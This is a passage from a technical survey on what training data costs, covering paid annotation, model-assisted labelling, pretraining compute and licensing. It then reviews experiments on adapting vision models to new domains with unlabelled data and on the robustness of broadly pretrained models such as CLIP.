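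Expert-written data for language models can cost far more per item. In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a worker called Katya describes answering an advertisement for writing work at $45 an hour or more. She joined several hundred people who were inventing questions for a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and a detailed checklist of what makes an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. At $45 an hour, a three-hour task would cost $135 before the review. Recruiters offer attorneys $400 an hour to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, the same task would cost $1,200, and a thousand such tasks would cost $1.2 million.

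*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Mercor, the company that hired Katya, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91 percent came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be about $410 million for those six months, though some of this pays for evaluating models rather than training them. In November, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), by Mercor's chief executive, announced another $750 million from investors at a valuation of $20 billion. Each label has become more expensive as models have improved, because strong models learn little from cheap labels.

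### How models reduce the labelling work

Annotators now seldom start from a blank image. For *Segment Anything* (2023), Meta built what it calls a data engine, in which a model and its annotators improve each other's work. The model outlines whatever object a person clicks on, and the outline is called a mask. The work had three stages:

1. Annotators clicked on objects and corrected the model's masks. The team retrained the model on the results, and the average time per mask fell from 34 to 14 seconds.
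2. The model filled in the masks it could predict reliably, and annotators added the objects it had missed. The time per mask rose back to 34 seconds, because the remaining objects were harder.
3. The model worked alone. The finished dataset has 1.1 billion masks.

*SAM 2* (2024) extended the method to video. Once the model could carry a mask from one frame to the next, labelling time per frame fell from 37.8 to 4.5 seconds.

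SAM 3 outlines every object that matches a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", and its data engine hands much of the checking to models too. One round goes like this:

1. Software picks images from a large pool, and a language model proposes phrases for each. Some deliberately name things that are absent but that SAM 3 is likely to "find" anyway.
2. The current version of SAM 3 draws a mask for every object it thinks matches the phrase.
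3. A verifier accepts or rejects each mask.
4. A verifier checks whether the accepted masks cover every matching object.
5. People correct the items that fail this last check.
6. The team retrains SAM 3 on the results and begins again.

At first, people did all the verifying. After they had worked through 4.3 million pairs of an image and a phrase, the team trained a language model on their decisions, and it took over most of the checks. It agreed with the human majority about as often as a single person did. Carion and colleagues then timed four ways of labelling the same set of food and drink images, a subject they had kept out of the models' training:

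| Method | Average seconds per phrase | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person without help | 90 | 236 | 71 |
| Person starting from proposed masks | 86 | 205 | 70 |
| Data engine with human verifiers | 50 | 207 | 30 |
| Data engine with AI verifiers | 23 | 152 | 6 |

The average time fell to a quarter, but 88.5 percent of the phrases named something absent, and most of the saving came from dismissing those quickly. Where the object was present, the time fell by only 36 percent. Annotators outlining dozens of real objects in a street scene would probably get the smaller saving. Proposed masks alone saved almost no time, and on video they made the work 40 percent slower, although annotators who started from them ended up with 9 percent more objects.

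The time saved by model assistance varies just as widely in other studies. In *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (2024), it cut annotation time by 94 percent on leaf images with sharp outlines and strong contrast, but by only 33 percent on chest X-rays, from 2.4 to 1.6 minutes. In *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022), annotation time fell from 50.5 to 37.5 seconds per object with no loss of accuracy. The savings are largest on images that a model already handles well, but a developer facing a distribution shift mostly needs labels for images that it handles poorly.

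Reported speed-ups also depend on the baseline. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of this literature, describes a comparison between a measured 34 seconds per mask and 108 seconds for older hand-drawn outlines, which researchers estimated from the number of corners. The kitchen result comes from one annotator who labelled 50 images twice, in a project where annotators became up to twice as fast with practice. SAM 2's baseline instead understates the gain over manual labelling, because its annotators already used the first Segment Anything model on each frame.

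Model assistance can introduce several kinds of error into the training data. In SAM 3's fully automatic labels, the most common error is a missed object. Carion and colleagues attribute the labels' lower quality mainly to the lack of human correction for incomplete sets of masks. A pedestrian without a mask is treated as background in the training data, so the next model learns to miss similar pedestrians.

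An error that the proposer and the verifier share is harder to catch. If both mistake a snow-covered sidewalk for road, the label passes and no person sees it. SAM 3's verifier for missing objects was typically worse than people in a new domain until the team gave it a few thousand labelled examples from that domain. SAM 3 itself performs poorly on thermal images and medical terms. People who start from a neat but wrong outline may also accept it too readily. A developer can estimate these errors by having people label a random sample from scratch, including items that passed every check.

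### Collecting and choosing unlabelled data

Unlabelled target images cost almost nothing when the conditions are easy to find. Sakaridis and colleagues recorded their Swiss video over several days of driving, using an ordinary action camera that takes 30 frames a second, or 108,000 an hour. Handling the images still adds some cost. Brödermann and colleagues, for example, had to blur faces and licence plates, which they did with partly automatic software.

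Pretraining needs far more images, and most of the effort goes into choosing them. *DINOv3* started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. Meta owns Instagram, so its researchers already had access to these images, which another developer would have to license or scrape. Instagram's moderators had also already removed much of the harmful material.

Popular subjects dominate such a pool. To balance it, the team used an older model, DINOv2, to group similar images into 200 million clusters, then grouped those into 8 million larger ones, and so on down to 25,000. Drawing evenly across the clusters left 1.689 billion images, about a tenth of the pool. The team added several public datasets and images resembling those in chosen reference datasets.

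This work improved results in shorter test runs. A model trained on the raw pool scored 70.1 percent at recognising plant and animal species, and one trained on the final mixture scored 87.0 percent. On ImageNet, a standard test of everyday objects, the score rose only from 84.8 to 87.2 percent. Curation seems to help most with fine distinctions that have few examples in a random sample of the web. It still relies on some human labelling, because annotators built some of the reference datasets.

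Storage is a minor cost. At an assumed 200 kilobytes per image, the raw pool fills 3.4 petabytes. Storing it at $20 per terabyte per month costs $68,000 a month, and storing only the curated tenth costs about $6,800.

### Computing

A single training run of the largest DINOv3 model took 61,440 hours on H100 chips and 47 megawatt-hours of electricity. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, the run cost about $154,000. The whole project used about 9 million chip-hours, or $22.5 million at the same price, because researchers also had to test many designs before the final run and train other models.

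Two other vision projects show the same gap. *DINOv2* (2023) used on the order of 200,000 chip-days in total, and *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025) used 3.75 million chip-hours in total.

| Project | One training run (chip-hours) | Whole project (chip-hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DINOv2* | 22,000 | about 4.8 million | about 220 |
| *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* | 5,763 | 3.75 million | about 650 |
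| *DINOv3* | 61,440 | about 9 million | about 150 |

The chips differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Totals of this size also occur outside vision. The speech model Moshi took 3 million chip-hours and 5 gigawatt-hours, according to *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026). A developer who repeats a published recipe needs roughly the compute and energy of one run, but one who has to invent a recipe for a new kind of sensor should expect to need much more.

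### Licences and legal risk

Developers usually don't pay the people who wrote or photographed their unlabelled data. Kandpal and Raffel estimated the cost of paying people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. They assumed a writing speed of 30 words a minute, with no time to think, and a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to about $2.14 per thousand words, or $2.1 billion per trillion words. Even at this rate, the text would cost at least ten times as much as training for every model, and about 300 times as much for GPT-4. For eight of the ten companies they examined, the text would cost more than a tenth of annual revenue.

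The estimate is deliberately low. It values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, while the publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing. But replacement cost is a poor guide to what a developer would have to pay for a text, since most people who post online don't write for a fee. Kandpal and Raffel also present the opposing view that developers owe writers nothing, because a model learns from text as a person learns from reading a blog post. Courts had not settled the question when the two wrote their paper.

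Developers already face licensing and legal costs. Kandpal and Raffel list licence deals with publishers such as The Atlantic, Vox Media and Wiley and with platforms such as Reddit and Shutterstock, as well as lawsuits by newspapers, authors and music companies. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. It agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books, or 20 times the $150 at which Kandpal and Raffel value a novel. The payment covers past copying and is not a licence fee, but it shows that data that looked free can become expensive years later. Public-domain and openly licensed text avoids most of this risk. Collections of such text now contain hundreds of billions to trillions of words, though they cover different subjects from the open web.

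### Rare events

Some cases are so rare that finding one costs far more than labelling it. Suppose an event occurs once in every $H$ hours of driving, an hour of driving costs $c_h$ and labelling the event costs $c_\ell$. The average cost of one labelled example is

$$H\,c_h + c_\ell$$

If an event occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving, a car and driver cost $30 an hour and the label costs $66, one labelled example costs $300,066. A method that needs no labels only reduces this to $300,000, because the event must still appear in its training data. Almost all of the money is spent on recording the event.

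A company with cars on the road has already paid for the driving, but it still has to search the recordings for useful events. Watching 10,000 hours of video at $20 an hour costs $200,000. If a filter flags one hour in every thousand, reviewing the flagged video costs $200. If the filter misses half the events, the company has to search twice as much video to find the same number, and reviewing costs $400. The misses are unlikely to be random, because a filter built from a trained model will tend to miss the events the model has learned least about, which are the ones the developer most needs.

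Carion and colleagues used such filters on a pool on the order of a million hours of video. They looked for moving scenes, searched for typed descriptions such as "group of dogs" and favoured crowded clips in which the current model lost track of objects. The resulting dataset has 52,500 clips averaging 14 seconds, about 200 hours in all. Such filtering works well for difficulties that someone can describe or that cause a visible failure, but people can't search for a hazard that nobody has imagined.

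Rare conditions that a forecast can predict are much easier to find. Sakaridis and colleagues note that BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, has 10,000 images with pixel labels, of which only 23 show fog. At that rate, a developer would have to go through about 435,000 images to find 1,000 foggy ones. Sakaridis's team instead drove out when it was foggy. A driver can't use a forecast to find a wheelchair user crossing an icy junction, and the datasets offer little coverage of such cases too. Cordts and colleagues dropped the rarest of their 30 classes from the benchmark, leaving 19, and Brödermann and colleagues put wheelchairs under "other".

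A very large unlabelled pool can help if it contains the event. An event that appears in one image in 10 million would appear about 1,700 times in 17 billion images. But people post what they find worth photographing, which rarely includes a hazard seen through a windscreen for half a second.

### Fixed and per-item costs

Pretraining is mostly a fixed cost, which a developer pays once however many tasks use the model. Labelling is mostly a cost per item. If a pretrained model costs $F$ and serves $K$ tasks, each of which needs $a$ dollars of further training and $n$ labels at $c$ dollars each, then

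$$\text{cost per task} = \frac{F}{K} + a + n\,c$$

With $F$ at $22.5 million, pretraining costs $2.25 million per task if it is spread over ten tasks and $22,500 per task if it is spread over a thousand. Suppose a road-scene task needs 1,600 labels without pretraining and 800 with it. At $66 a label, pretraining saves $52,800 per task, so it pays for itself after about 426 tasks if $a$ is negligible. If the developer can follow a known recipe and pay only for the final run, three tasks are enough. The halving is an invented figure, and finding the real reduction would require experiments that compare spending on labels with spending on pretraining.

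Most developers never pay $F$, because they can download the finished model. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) adapted a DINOv3 model to recognise British wildlife in pictures from automatic cameras. One training run took 91 minutes on a single graphics card and used 0.39 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs about 12 cents at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nearly all of the remaining cost is for labels, including test labels, which a safety claim may require in large numbers.

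Labelling also takes up-front work, and model assistance adds to it. In the first phase of SAM 3's data collection, human verifiers worked through 4.3 million pairs. If each pair took 50 seconds, as in the later timing test, that phase alone took about 60,000 hours. Only after that could the team label a new pair with 23 seconds of human time. A hospital that wants 500 labelled scans could not justify building such a labelling system, but it can use an existing one if its scans are similar enough to the data that system already handles.

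## Experiments on adapting to a new domain with unlabelled data

A developer with thousands of unlabelled target images can train on them in several ways. To measure the benefit, researchers train the same network with and without these images and test both versions on labelled target images. The most informative experiments add a *fully labelled control*, a model trained on the same examples as the other methods but with their true labels. The control shows how much more the developer could have gained by paying for labels.

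*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) reports this comparison for three kinds of method: feature matching, self-training and self-supervised training.

### How the methods work

Feature matching trains a network to describe source and target images in similar terms. One part of the network, the featurizer, turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Another part, the head, turns the features into a class. Training minimises

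$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + w\,L_{\text{gap}}$$

where $L_{\text{labels}}$ is the loss on labelled source images, $L_{\text{gap}}$ measures how far the source features differ from the target features, and the developer chooses the weight $w$. CORAL (correlation alignment) calculates the gap directly:

$$L_{\text{gap}} = \lVert m_S - m_T \rVert^2 + \lVert C_S - C_T \rVert_F^2$$

Here $m_S$ and $m_T$ are the average features of a batch of source images and a batch of target images. The covariance matrices $C_S$ and $C_T$ record how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. If a brightness feature averages 0.4 on clear streets and 0.8 on snowy ones, it adds 0.16 to the first term, and training pushes the featurizer to rescale or replace it.

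DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) measures the gap with a second network, the discriminator. Each training step goes like this:

1. The featurizer processes a batch of labelled source images and a batch of unlabelled target images.
2. The discriminator guesses which batch each list of features came from, and training adjusts it to guess better.
3. Training adjusts the featurizer to make those guesses worse, while also keeping the error on the source labels low.

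Neither method checks that snowy sidewalks end up near clear sidewalks and not near clear roads.

Self-training uses pseudo-labels. FixMatch creates them afresh in every batch:

1. It flips an unlabelled image at random, and the model predicts a class.
2. If the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, the prediction becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise, the image has no effect on this step.
3. It distorts the same image heavily, for example by shifting the colours, rotating it and blanking out a patch. The model then trains to give the distorted image the pseudo-label.

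Noisy Student updates its pseudo-labels much less often. A teacher model first trains on the labelled source images until it stops improving, then labels all the unlabelled images once. A student model trains on both sets, with the images heavily distorted and half of the model's final features switched off at random. The student then becomes the next teacher. Sagawa's team ran two rounds.

The model undergoes self-supervised training on the target inputs before it learns the task. SwAV makes several cropped and recoloured versions of each unlabelled image and trains the network to put them in the same cluster. The developer then adds a new head and fine-tunes the network on labelled source images. For text, the team used masked language modelling, which hides 15 percent of the words or word pieces and trains the model to restore them.

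### Results on WILDS 2.0

The eight datasets in WILDS 2.0 include photographs, satellite images, tissue slides, molecules and text. Sagawa and colleagues kept the labelled data of an earlier benchmark and added 14.5 million unlabelled examples. For each method and dataset, they tried ten random settings, then repeated the training several times with the best one. The baseline was ordinary training on the labelled source data alone, with the same image distortions as the other methods where these applied.

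On four datasets, the team created the "unlabelled" examples by hiding existing labels, so it could restore those labels to train a fully labelled control. If ordinary training scores $s$, the best method using unlabelled data scores $u$ and the control scores $\ell$, that method closes a fraction $(u-s)/(\ell-s)$ of the gap between ordinary training and the control.

| Task and score | Ordinary training | Best unlabelled method | Fully labelled control | Share of gap closed |
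|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images, accuracy in the worst region | 34.8 | 37.8 | 58.7 | 13% |
| Animal species in camera-trap photos, macro F1 | 32.2 | 32.1 | 44.0 | none |
| Toxic online comments, accuracy for the worst group | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.4 | 11% |
| Star ratings of reviews, accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 54.2 | 53.9 | 56.4 | none |

Macro F1 combines missed animals and false alarms into one score per species and averages these scores. On satellite images, Noisy Student gained 3.0 points, about an eighth of the 23.9 points that labels added. The gain on comments is too small to distinguish from the variation between repeated runs of the same method, which was about two points.

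The clearest success was in tumour detection, where the network classifies pieces of lymph-node tissue as tumour or normal. The test slides come from a hospital that supplied none of the labelled training data. SwAV raised accuracy on them from 82.0 to 91.4 percent, removing about half of the errors. Ordinary training scored 90.6 percent on slides from the original hospitals, so SwAV recovered all the accuracy lost by changing hospitals. The experiments did not include a comparison network trained with labels from the new hospital, but those labels might have added little.

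Some of that gain may have come from pretraining in general, because the satellite and camera-trap networks were already pretrained on ImageNet and the tumour network was not. There was also only one target hospital. Three other methods did much worse than ordinary training when given the same unlabelled slides. FixMatch scored 71.0 percent, DANN 68.4 and simple pseudo-labelling 67.7.

On the remaining datasets, every method scored below ordinary training. The tasks were estimating wealth from satellite images, finding wheat heads in photographs of fields, and predicting the biological activity of molecules.

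### Why the results differ

The gains on tumours and satellite images came from unlabelled images of the target domain. The camera-trap methods instead used images from 3,215 other cameras and none from the test cameras. These images still contained useful information that the methods could not extract without labels, since the control gained 11.8 points by training on labelled images from the same 3,215 cameras. About 13 percent of the 819,120 unlabelled images showed species outside the labelled set, so any pseudo-label on them was wrong. The control excluded these images.

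The origin of labelled examples can matter too. On product reviews, the control used 268,761 labelled reviews by the target reviewers and scored 56.4. Adding 2.9 million labelled reviews by other people instead gave a score of 54.7, barely above ordinary training.

Standard benchmarks often avoid the problem of irrelevant images. Tejankar and Pirsiavash (2019) pointed out in *A simple baseline for domain adaptation using rotation prediction* that benchmark builders usually pick target images from the classes of interest and then remove the labels. The builders of VisDA-17 also cropped each photograph around the object. This selection is a hidden form of supervision. Some methods push the model to be confident about every unlabelled image, which makes sense only if each image belongs to one of the known classes. Adding images from other classes greatly reduced the accuracy of leading methods.

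Sagawa and colleagues ran their own code on one such benchmark, DomainNet, where the model learns from photographs and has to recognise sketches. FixMatch raised accuracy from 35.9 to 50.2 percent, so faulty code is unlikely to explain its failures on WILDS.

Image distortions explain some of the remaining differences. FixMatch and SwAV rely on a distorted image keeping its label, but cropping a photograph of a field can remove the wheat heads the model should find. Distortions for molecules are not well developed, and the team used none for text. Where distortions suit the task, they can help even without unlabelled data. On the tumour slides, they raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 70.8 to 82.0 percent, a larger gain than SwAV then added. One of these distortions varies the colours, which imitates the different stains that hospitals use.

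Wrong pseudo-labels can also reinforce themselves. FixMatch assigns labels and trains on them from the start, when the model is still poor, whereas Noisy Student uses labels from a fully trained teacher model. On both the tumour and the satellite images, Noisy Student did better than ordinary training and FixMatch did worse. The team suggests that constantly changing pseudo-labels may do harm, though the two methods also differ in other ways, such as the confidence threshold.

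More recent methods try to limit this damage. *Revisiting Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied adaptation without the source data, which a hospital may be unable to share. A common approach makes the model's predictions for each target image more like those for its nearest neighbours and less like those for the rest of the batch. In a batch of 64 images spread evenly over 12 classes, an image has about five others of its own class, and the approach wrongly makes its prediction less like those for most of them. The neighbours can also be of the wrong class, because the shift distorts the features used to find them. The paper's method gives uncertain images a set of possible labels instead of a single label, which improved accuracy on standard benchmarks.

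### A task where unlabelled data nearly replaced labels

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, found that unlabelled images protect against such attacks almost as well as labelled ones. An attack can succeed only if the model was already wrong about the original image or if a small change flips its prediction. This gives

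$$R_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; R_{\text{ordinary}} + R_{\text{flip}}$$

where $R_{\text{attack}}$ is the error rate under attack, $R_{\text{ordinary}}$ the error rate on unchanged images, and $R_{\text{flip}}$ the share of images whose prediction an attacker can flip. An earlier model classified 87 percent of ordinary test images correctly but only 46 percent under attack, so most of its errors came from flips. Measuring a flip requires only two predictions from the model, with no true label.

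The team trained on 4,000 labelled pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and added 32,000 more without labels. Accuracy under attack rose from 32.5 to 54.1 percent. With true labels on the added pictures, it rose to 55.5 percent, so the unlabelled pictures gave about 94 percent of the gain that labelled ones did. On photographs of house numbers, the figure was about 91 percent.

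Accuracy under attack stayed roughly flat as the share of wrong pseudo-labels rose from 7 to 23 percent. In a similar test, ordinary accuracy fell by almost 0.8 points for each extra percentage point of wrong labels. A mislabelled picture can still teach a model to give the same answer before and after a small change to the picture.

The extra images in the main test came from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so there was no shift to overcome. When the team replaced them with filtered web images, accuracy under attack fell by 5.5 points. In a larger test, 500,000 web images gave worse results than 200,000, which the team attributes to the larger set containing more unrelated images. Stable predictions help against attacks, but if a model misclassifies a snow-covered sidewalk, they would only preserve the mistake.

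### Changing class proportions

Feature matching can fail when class proportions change, as the earlier example of cyclists and pedestrians showed. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested whether other methods share this weakness. They took 56 pairs of source and target domains from 14 datasets and resampled the target data to change the class proportions by different amounts. They then trained more than 30,000 models to test 13 methods on the resulting 560 pairs.

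With the original proportions, popular methods often beat a model trained only on the source. As the change grew more severe, their accuracy fell, often to below that of the source-only model. The failures affected self-training as well as feature matching. The team found a remedy that works with almost any method:

1. Before each pass through the data, draw equal numbers of source examples from each class and equal numbers of target examples with each pseudo-label.
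2. After training, estimate the class proportions in the target domain and use them to adjust the model's probabilities.

If $p(y)$ is the model's probability for class $y$ and $\hat q(y)$ is the estimated share of that class in the target, the adjusted probability is

$$p'(y) = \frac{\hat q(y)\,p(y)}{\sum_k \hat q(k)\,p(k)}$$

Suppose the model gives a figure a 60 percent chance of being a pedestrian and a 40 percent chance of being a cyclist, in a city where 80 percent of such figures are cyclists and the rest are pedestrians. Multiplying each probability by that class's share in the city gives 0.12 for pedestrian and 0.32 for cyclist, so the adjusted probability of a cyclist is 0.32/0.44, or about 73 percent.

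The remedy often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy when class proportions changed a lot, and changed accuracy by less than half a point when they stayed the same. Standard methods with the remedy also did much better than methods designed for such changes. But the remedy has to estimate the target proportions from the model's own predictions, so it relies on each class looking fairly similar in both domains.

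### More unlabelled images or a better network

*UDA-Bench* (Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker, 2024) measured how much the methods gain from more unlabelled images. Removing 75 percent of the unlabelled target images usually lowered accuracy by about one point or less, whereas doubling the labelled source data raised it by up to 10 points. In methods like DANN, the extra unlabelled images probably help little because the discriminator stops improving after about a quarter of them, so the training signal it gives the featurizer barely improves either.

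A plateau is compatible with the theory of Ben-David and colleagues, although the team argues that this result contradicts it. The team takes the theory to mean that more unlabelled data reduces the target error. But in the theory's bound, more unlabelled data shrinks only the sampling margin, while the true distance between the domains and the term that depends on target labels remain.

Choosing a better network can help as much as adapting an old one. On a DomainNet task that goes from photographs to clip art, ResNet-50, the usual network in this research, reached 54.5 percent accuracy with the best published adaptation method. A Swin transformer of similar size reached 55.5 percent with no adaptation. Adaptation also helped less as networks improved. The best method raised accuracy by a relative 20 percent with ResNet-50, but by only 7 percent with Swin. To save computing time, Kalluri's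 team kept the settings from the original papers, which researchers had mostly chosen for ResNet-50. Better tuning might recover some of the lost benefit.

The type of shift mattered too. The team compared four adaptation methods on three tasks, using the same ImageNet pretraining throughout:

| Shift | Accuracy without adaptation | Accuracy with the four methods |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs to clip art | 41.5 | 42.4 to 50.8 |
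| Photographs of birds to drawings | 50.2 | 59.8 to 62.9 |
| Places in the USA to places in Asia | 34.6 | 26.9 to 33.0 |

All four methods helped when the style of the picture changed but did harm when the geography changed. Developers of road vehicles and medical devices often face changes in geography, so results on drawings and clip art are poor evidence of how well these methods will work for them.

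Published gains can also reflect differences unrelated to adaptation. Kalluri and colleagues switched off adaptation in the original code of several methods and trained only on the source data. The programs should then have reached the same accuracy, but their results varied widely. One used a deeper classifier, for example, and another averaged predictions over ten crops of each test image.

### Choosing a model without target labels

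The developer must choose settings for each method, such as the weight $w$, the confidence threshold and when to stop training. A developer with only unlabelled target data cannot choose them in the obvious way, by comparing candidate models on labelled target images.

Researchers often choose settings using labels from outside the source domain. Sagawa and colleagues used labelled data from separate validation domains, such as a hospital that was neither a source nor the target. This reveals nothing about the target but still requires labels, and the validation set for product reviews had 100,050 of them. On DomainNet, they followed common practice and tuned on target labels, which they acknowledge overstates real performance. Li and colleagues also tuned their bad-weather method on target labels.

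Garg and colleagues criticise the many papers that call their methods unsupervised but tune them on target labels. The practice has continued. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) chose its model without target labels in one test, but the results for all the competing methods were their best accuracies as measured with those labels.

Researchers have proposed many scores for choosing a model without target labels. These include accuracy on the source, confidence on the target, and deep embedded validation, which measures errors on labelled source examples and gives more weight to examples that resemble the target.

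Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, tested 13 such scores on medical images. They used ten adaptation methods to train models on eleven shifts between sets of brain scans, chest X-rays or eye images, and saved more than 80,000 versions of these models. Each task was to decide whether a patient had a certain disease. The results below are averages over the eleven shifts and give equal weight to patients with and without the disease.

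| How the model was chosen or trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chosen by the best label-free score for each shift | 78.2 |
| Average prediction of the models that all the scores chose | 78.0 |
| Chosen with a few target labels | 79.5 |
| Best adapted model, chosen with all target labels | 84.5 |
| Trained on labelled target data | 87.5 |

The first row is optimistic because the researchers needed target labels to identify the best score, which differed from shift to shift. No score was reliable in every case. On one pair of brain-scan datasets, source accuracy ranked the saved versions of a single method fairly well, and its correlation with their true target accuracy was 0.57. When the researchers pooled the leading versions of all the methods, the correlation fell to −0.04.

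The 84.5 is probably too high as well. For brain scans, the researchers picked the best of more than a thousand versions on about 100 target scans and reported its accuracy on those same scans. With so many versions and so few scans, part of the best score is luck. The inflated 84.5 makes the loss from choosing without labels look larger than it is, while the inflated 78.2 makes it look smaller, so the true loss could be above or below the six points in the table.

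Agreement between models partly solves the problem of choosing a model without labels. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, used each label-free score to select one version of each method and averaged the selected versions' predictions. They then chose the single model that agreed most with this average. Over seven shifts, its accuracy was 84.5 percent, compared with 81.5 percent for the best single score and 90.8 percent for the best available model. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) reports a similar advantage on camera-trap images, where the model chosen by source accuracy was 9.8 points worse than the best candidate and the model chosen by agreement was 0.9 points worse.

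Agreement between models is a poor basis for choosing one when many of them make the same mistake. On one chest X-ray shift in the larger medical study, averaging the nominated models' predictions gave an accuracy of 55.1 percent, close to chance, while the model chosen using the best single score reached 74.9 percent. If most candidates label a snow-covered sidewalk as road, a developer who relies on agreement will favour a model that makes the same error.

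A few target labels can be more useful for choosing a model than any of these scores. When the target domain was a set of children's chest X-rays, the model chosen with the best label-free score had 79.1 percent accuracy. Choosing with labels for 5 percent of the target validation images, fewer than 300, gave a model with 85.0 percent accuracy.

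## Experiments on pretraining with very broad data

The adaptation methods above need unlabelled images chosen for a particular target. Broad pretraining happens earlier, usually before the developer knows the target, and often uses hundreds of millions of images from the web. The resulting models often lose less accuracy under distribution shift than models trained on a single dataset. Researchers have disagreed about why, and the answer affects whether a developer can expect the same benefit in a new setting.

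### How the models learn without task labels

CLIP learns from images and the text that accompanies them online. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it at OpenAI on 400 million such pairs. An image encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for each caption. One training step goes like this:

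1. Take a batch of 32,768 images and their captions.
2. Compute the similarity of every image to every caption.
3. Adjust both encoders to raise the similarity of the 32,768 true pairs and lower that of the billion or so false ones.

If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of image $i$ to caption $j$, the loss for image $i$ is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the probability the model gives the true caption, and $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect it. Suppose a batch has three captions, with similarities of 0.3 for the true one and 0.2 and 0.1 for the others. With $\tau$ at 0.1, the true caption gets a probability of 67 percent. Training also applies the same formula from captions to images and averages the two losses.

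To use CLIP as a classifier, a developer writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a road" and "a photo of a sidewalk". The model picks the class whose text is most similar to the image. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet this way, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

Captions are still labels of a kind. People wrote them for their own reasons, so they cost the developer almost nothing but are often vague or irrelevant. Radford and colleagues considered a public set of 100 million Flickr photos, but many of the titles were automatic filenames, and only 15 million photos had a title or description in English. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, searched the text of those 15 million for the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.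 Only 11.4 percent of the photos had text naming exactly one class.

The DINO family, which includes DINOv3, trains on images without text. A teacher network and a student network process different crops of the same image, and the student learns to produce the same output as the teacher. A crop of a car's wheel and a crop of its door should therefore get similar features, although neither is labelled as part of a car. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. In the later versions, the student also has to predict the teacher's features for patches of the image that are masked in the student's input.

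*DINOv3* reports that during long training runs of the larger models, the features of individual patches gradually became less useful for tasks such as segmentation. The remedy, Gram anchoring, measures how similar each patch is to every other patch in the same image and keeps these similarities close to those that an earlier version of the network produced. Two patches of road then stay similar to each other even as their features change.

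### Why CLIP loses less accuracy under shift

A model that is better on ordinary images usually does better on unusual ones too, so raw accuracy under a shift is a poor measure of robustness. Fang's team used a measure called effective robustness, which corrects for this. Researchers take many models trained only on ImageNet and fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy under the shift from accuracy on ImageNet. For any other model, effective robustness is

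$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}})$$

ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set whose makers tried to repeat ImageNet's original collection process. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on it, while CLIP loses about 6. If CLIP and one of these models both score 75 percent on ImageNet, CLIP scores about 6 points higher on ImageNet-V2, and that difference is its effective robustness.

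Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes and found evidence against four of them:

- **Number of images.** Earlier studies had trained models on random subsets of a dataset. Smaller subsets lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.
- **Captions during training.** The team recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. Models trained on this text were no more robust than models trained on the class labels of the same images, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP.
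- **Wording of the class descriptions.** In more than a hundred tests, the wording changed accuracy considerably. It raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would.
- **Contrastive loss.** Image-only methods such as SwAV showed little or no effective robustness after pretraining on ImageNet.

To test the remaining factor, the choice of images, Fang's team pretrained a network on the 15 million Flickr photos without their text, then fine-tuned it on the 11.4 percent whose text named one class. It scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the photos and text scored 37.9 and 19.9 percent, with similar effective robustness. The team concluded that captions help mainly by making it easy to assemble a diverse training set.

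Later experiments suggest a somewhat larger role for captions. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) also compared CLIP with ordinary classifiers. More varied images made both more robust, but CLIP stayed ahead throughout. They suggest that the richer information in captions explains CLIP's lead.

### Test images that were no longer unfamiliar

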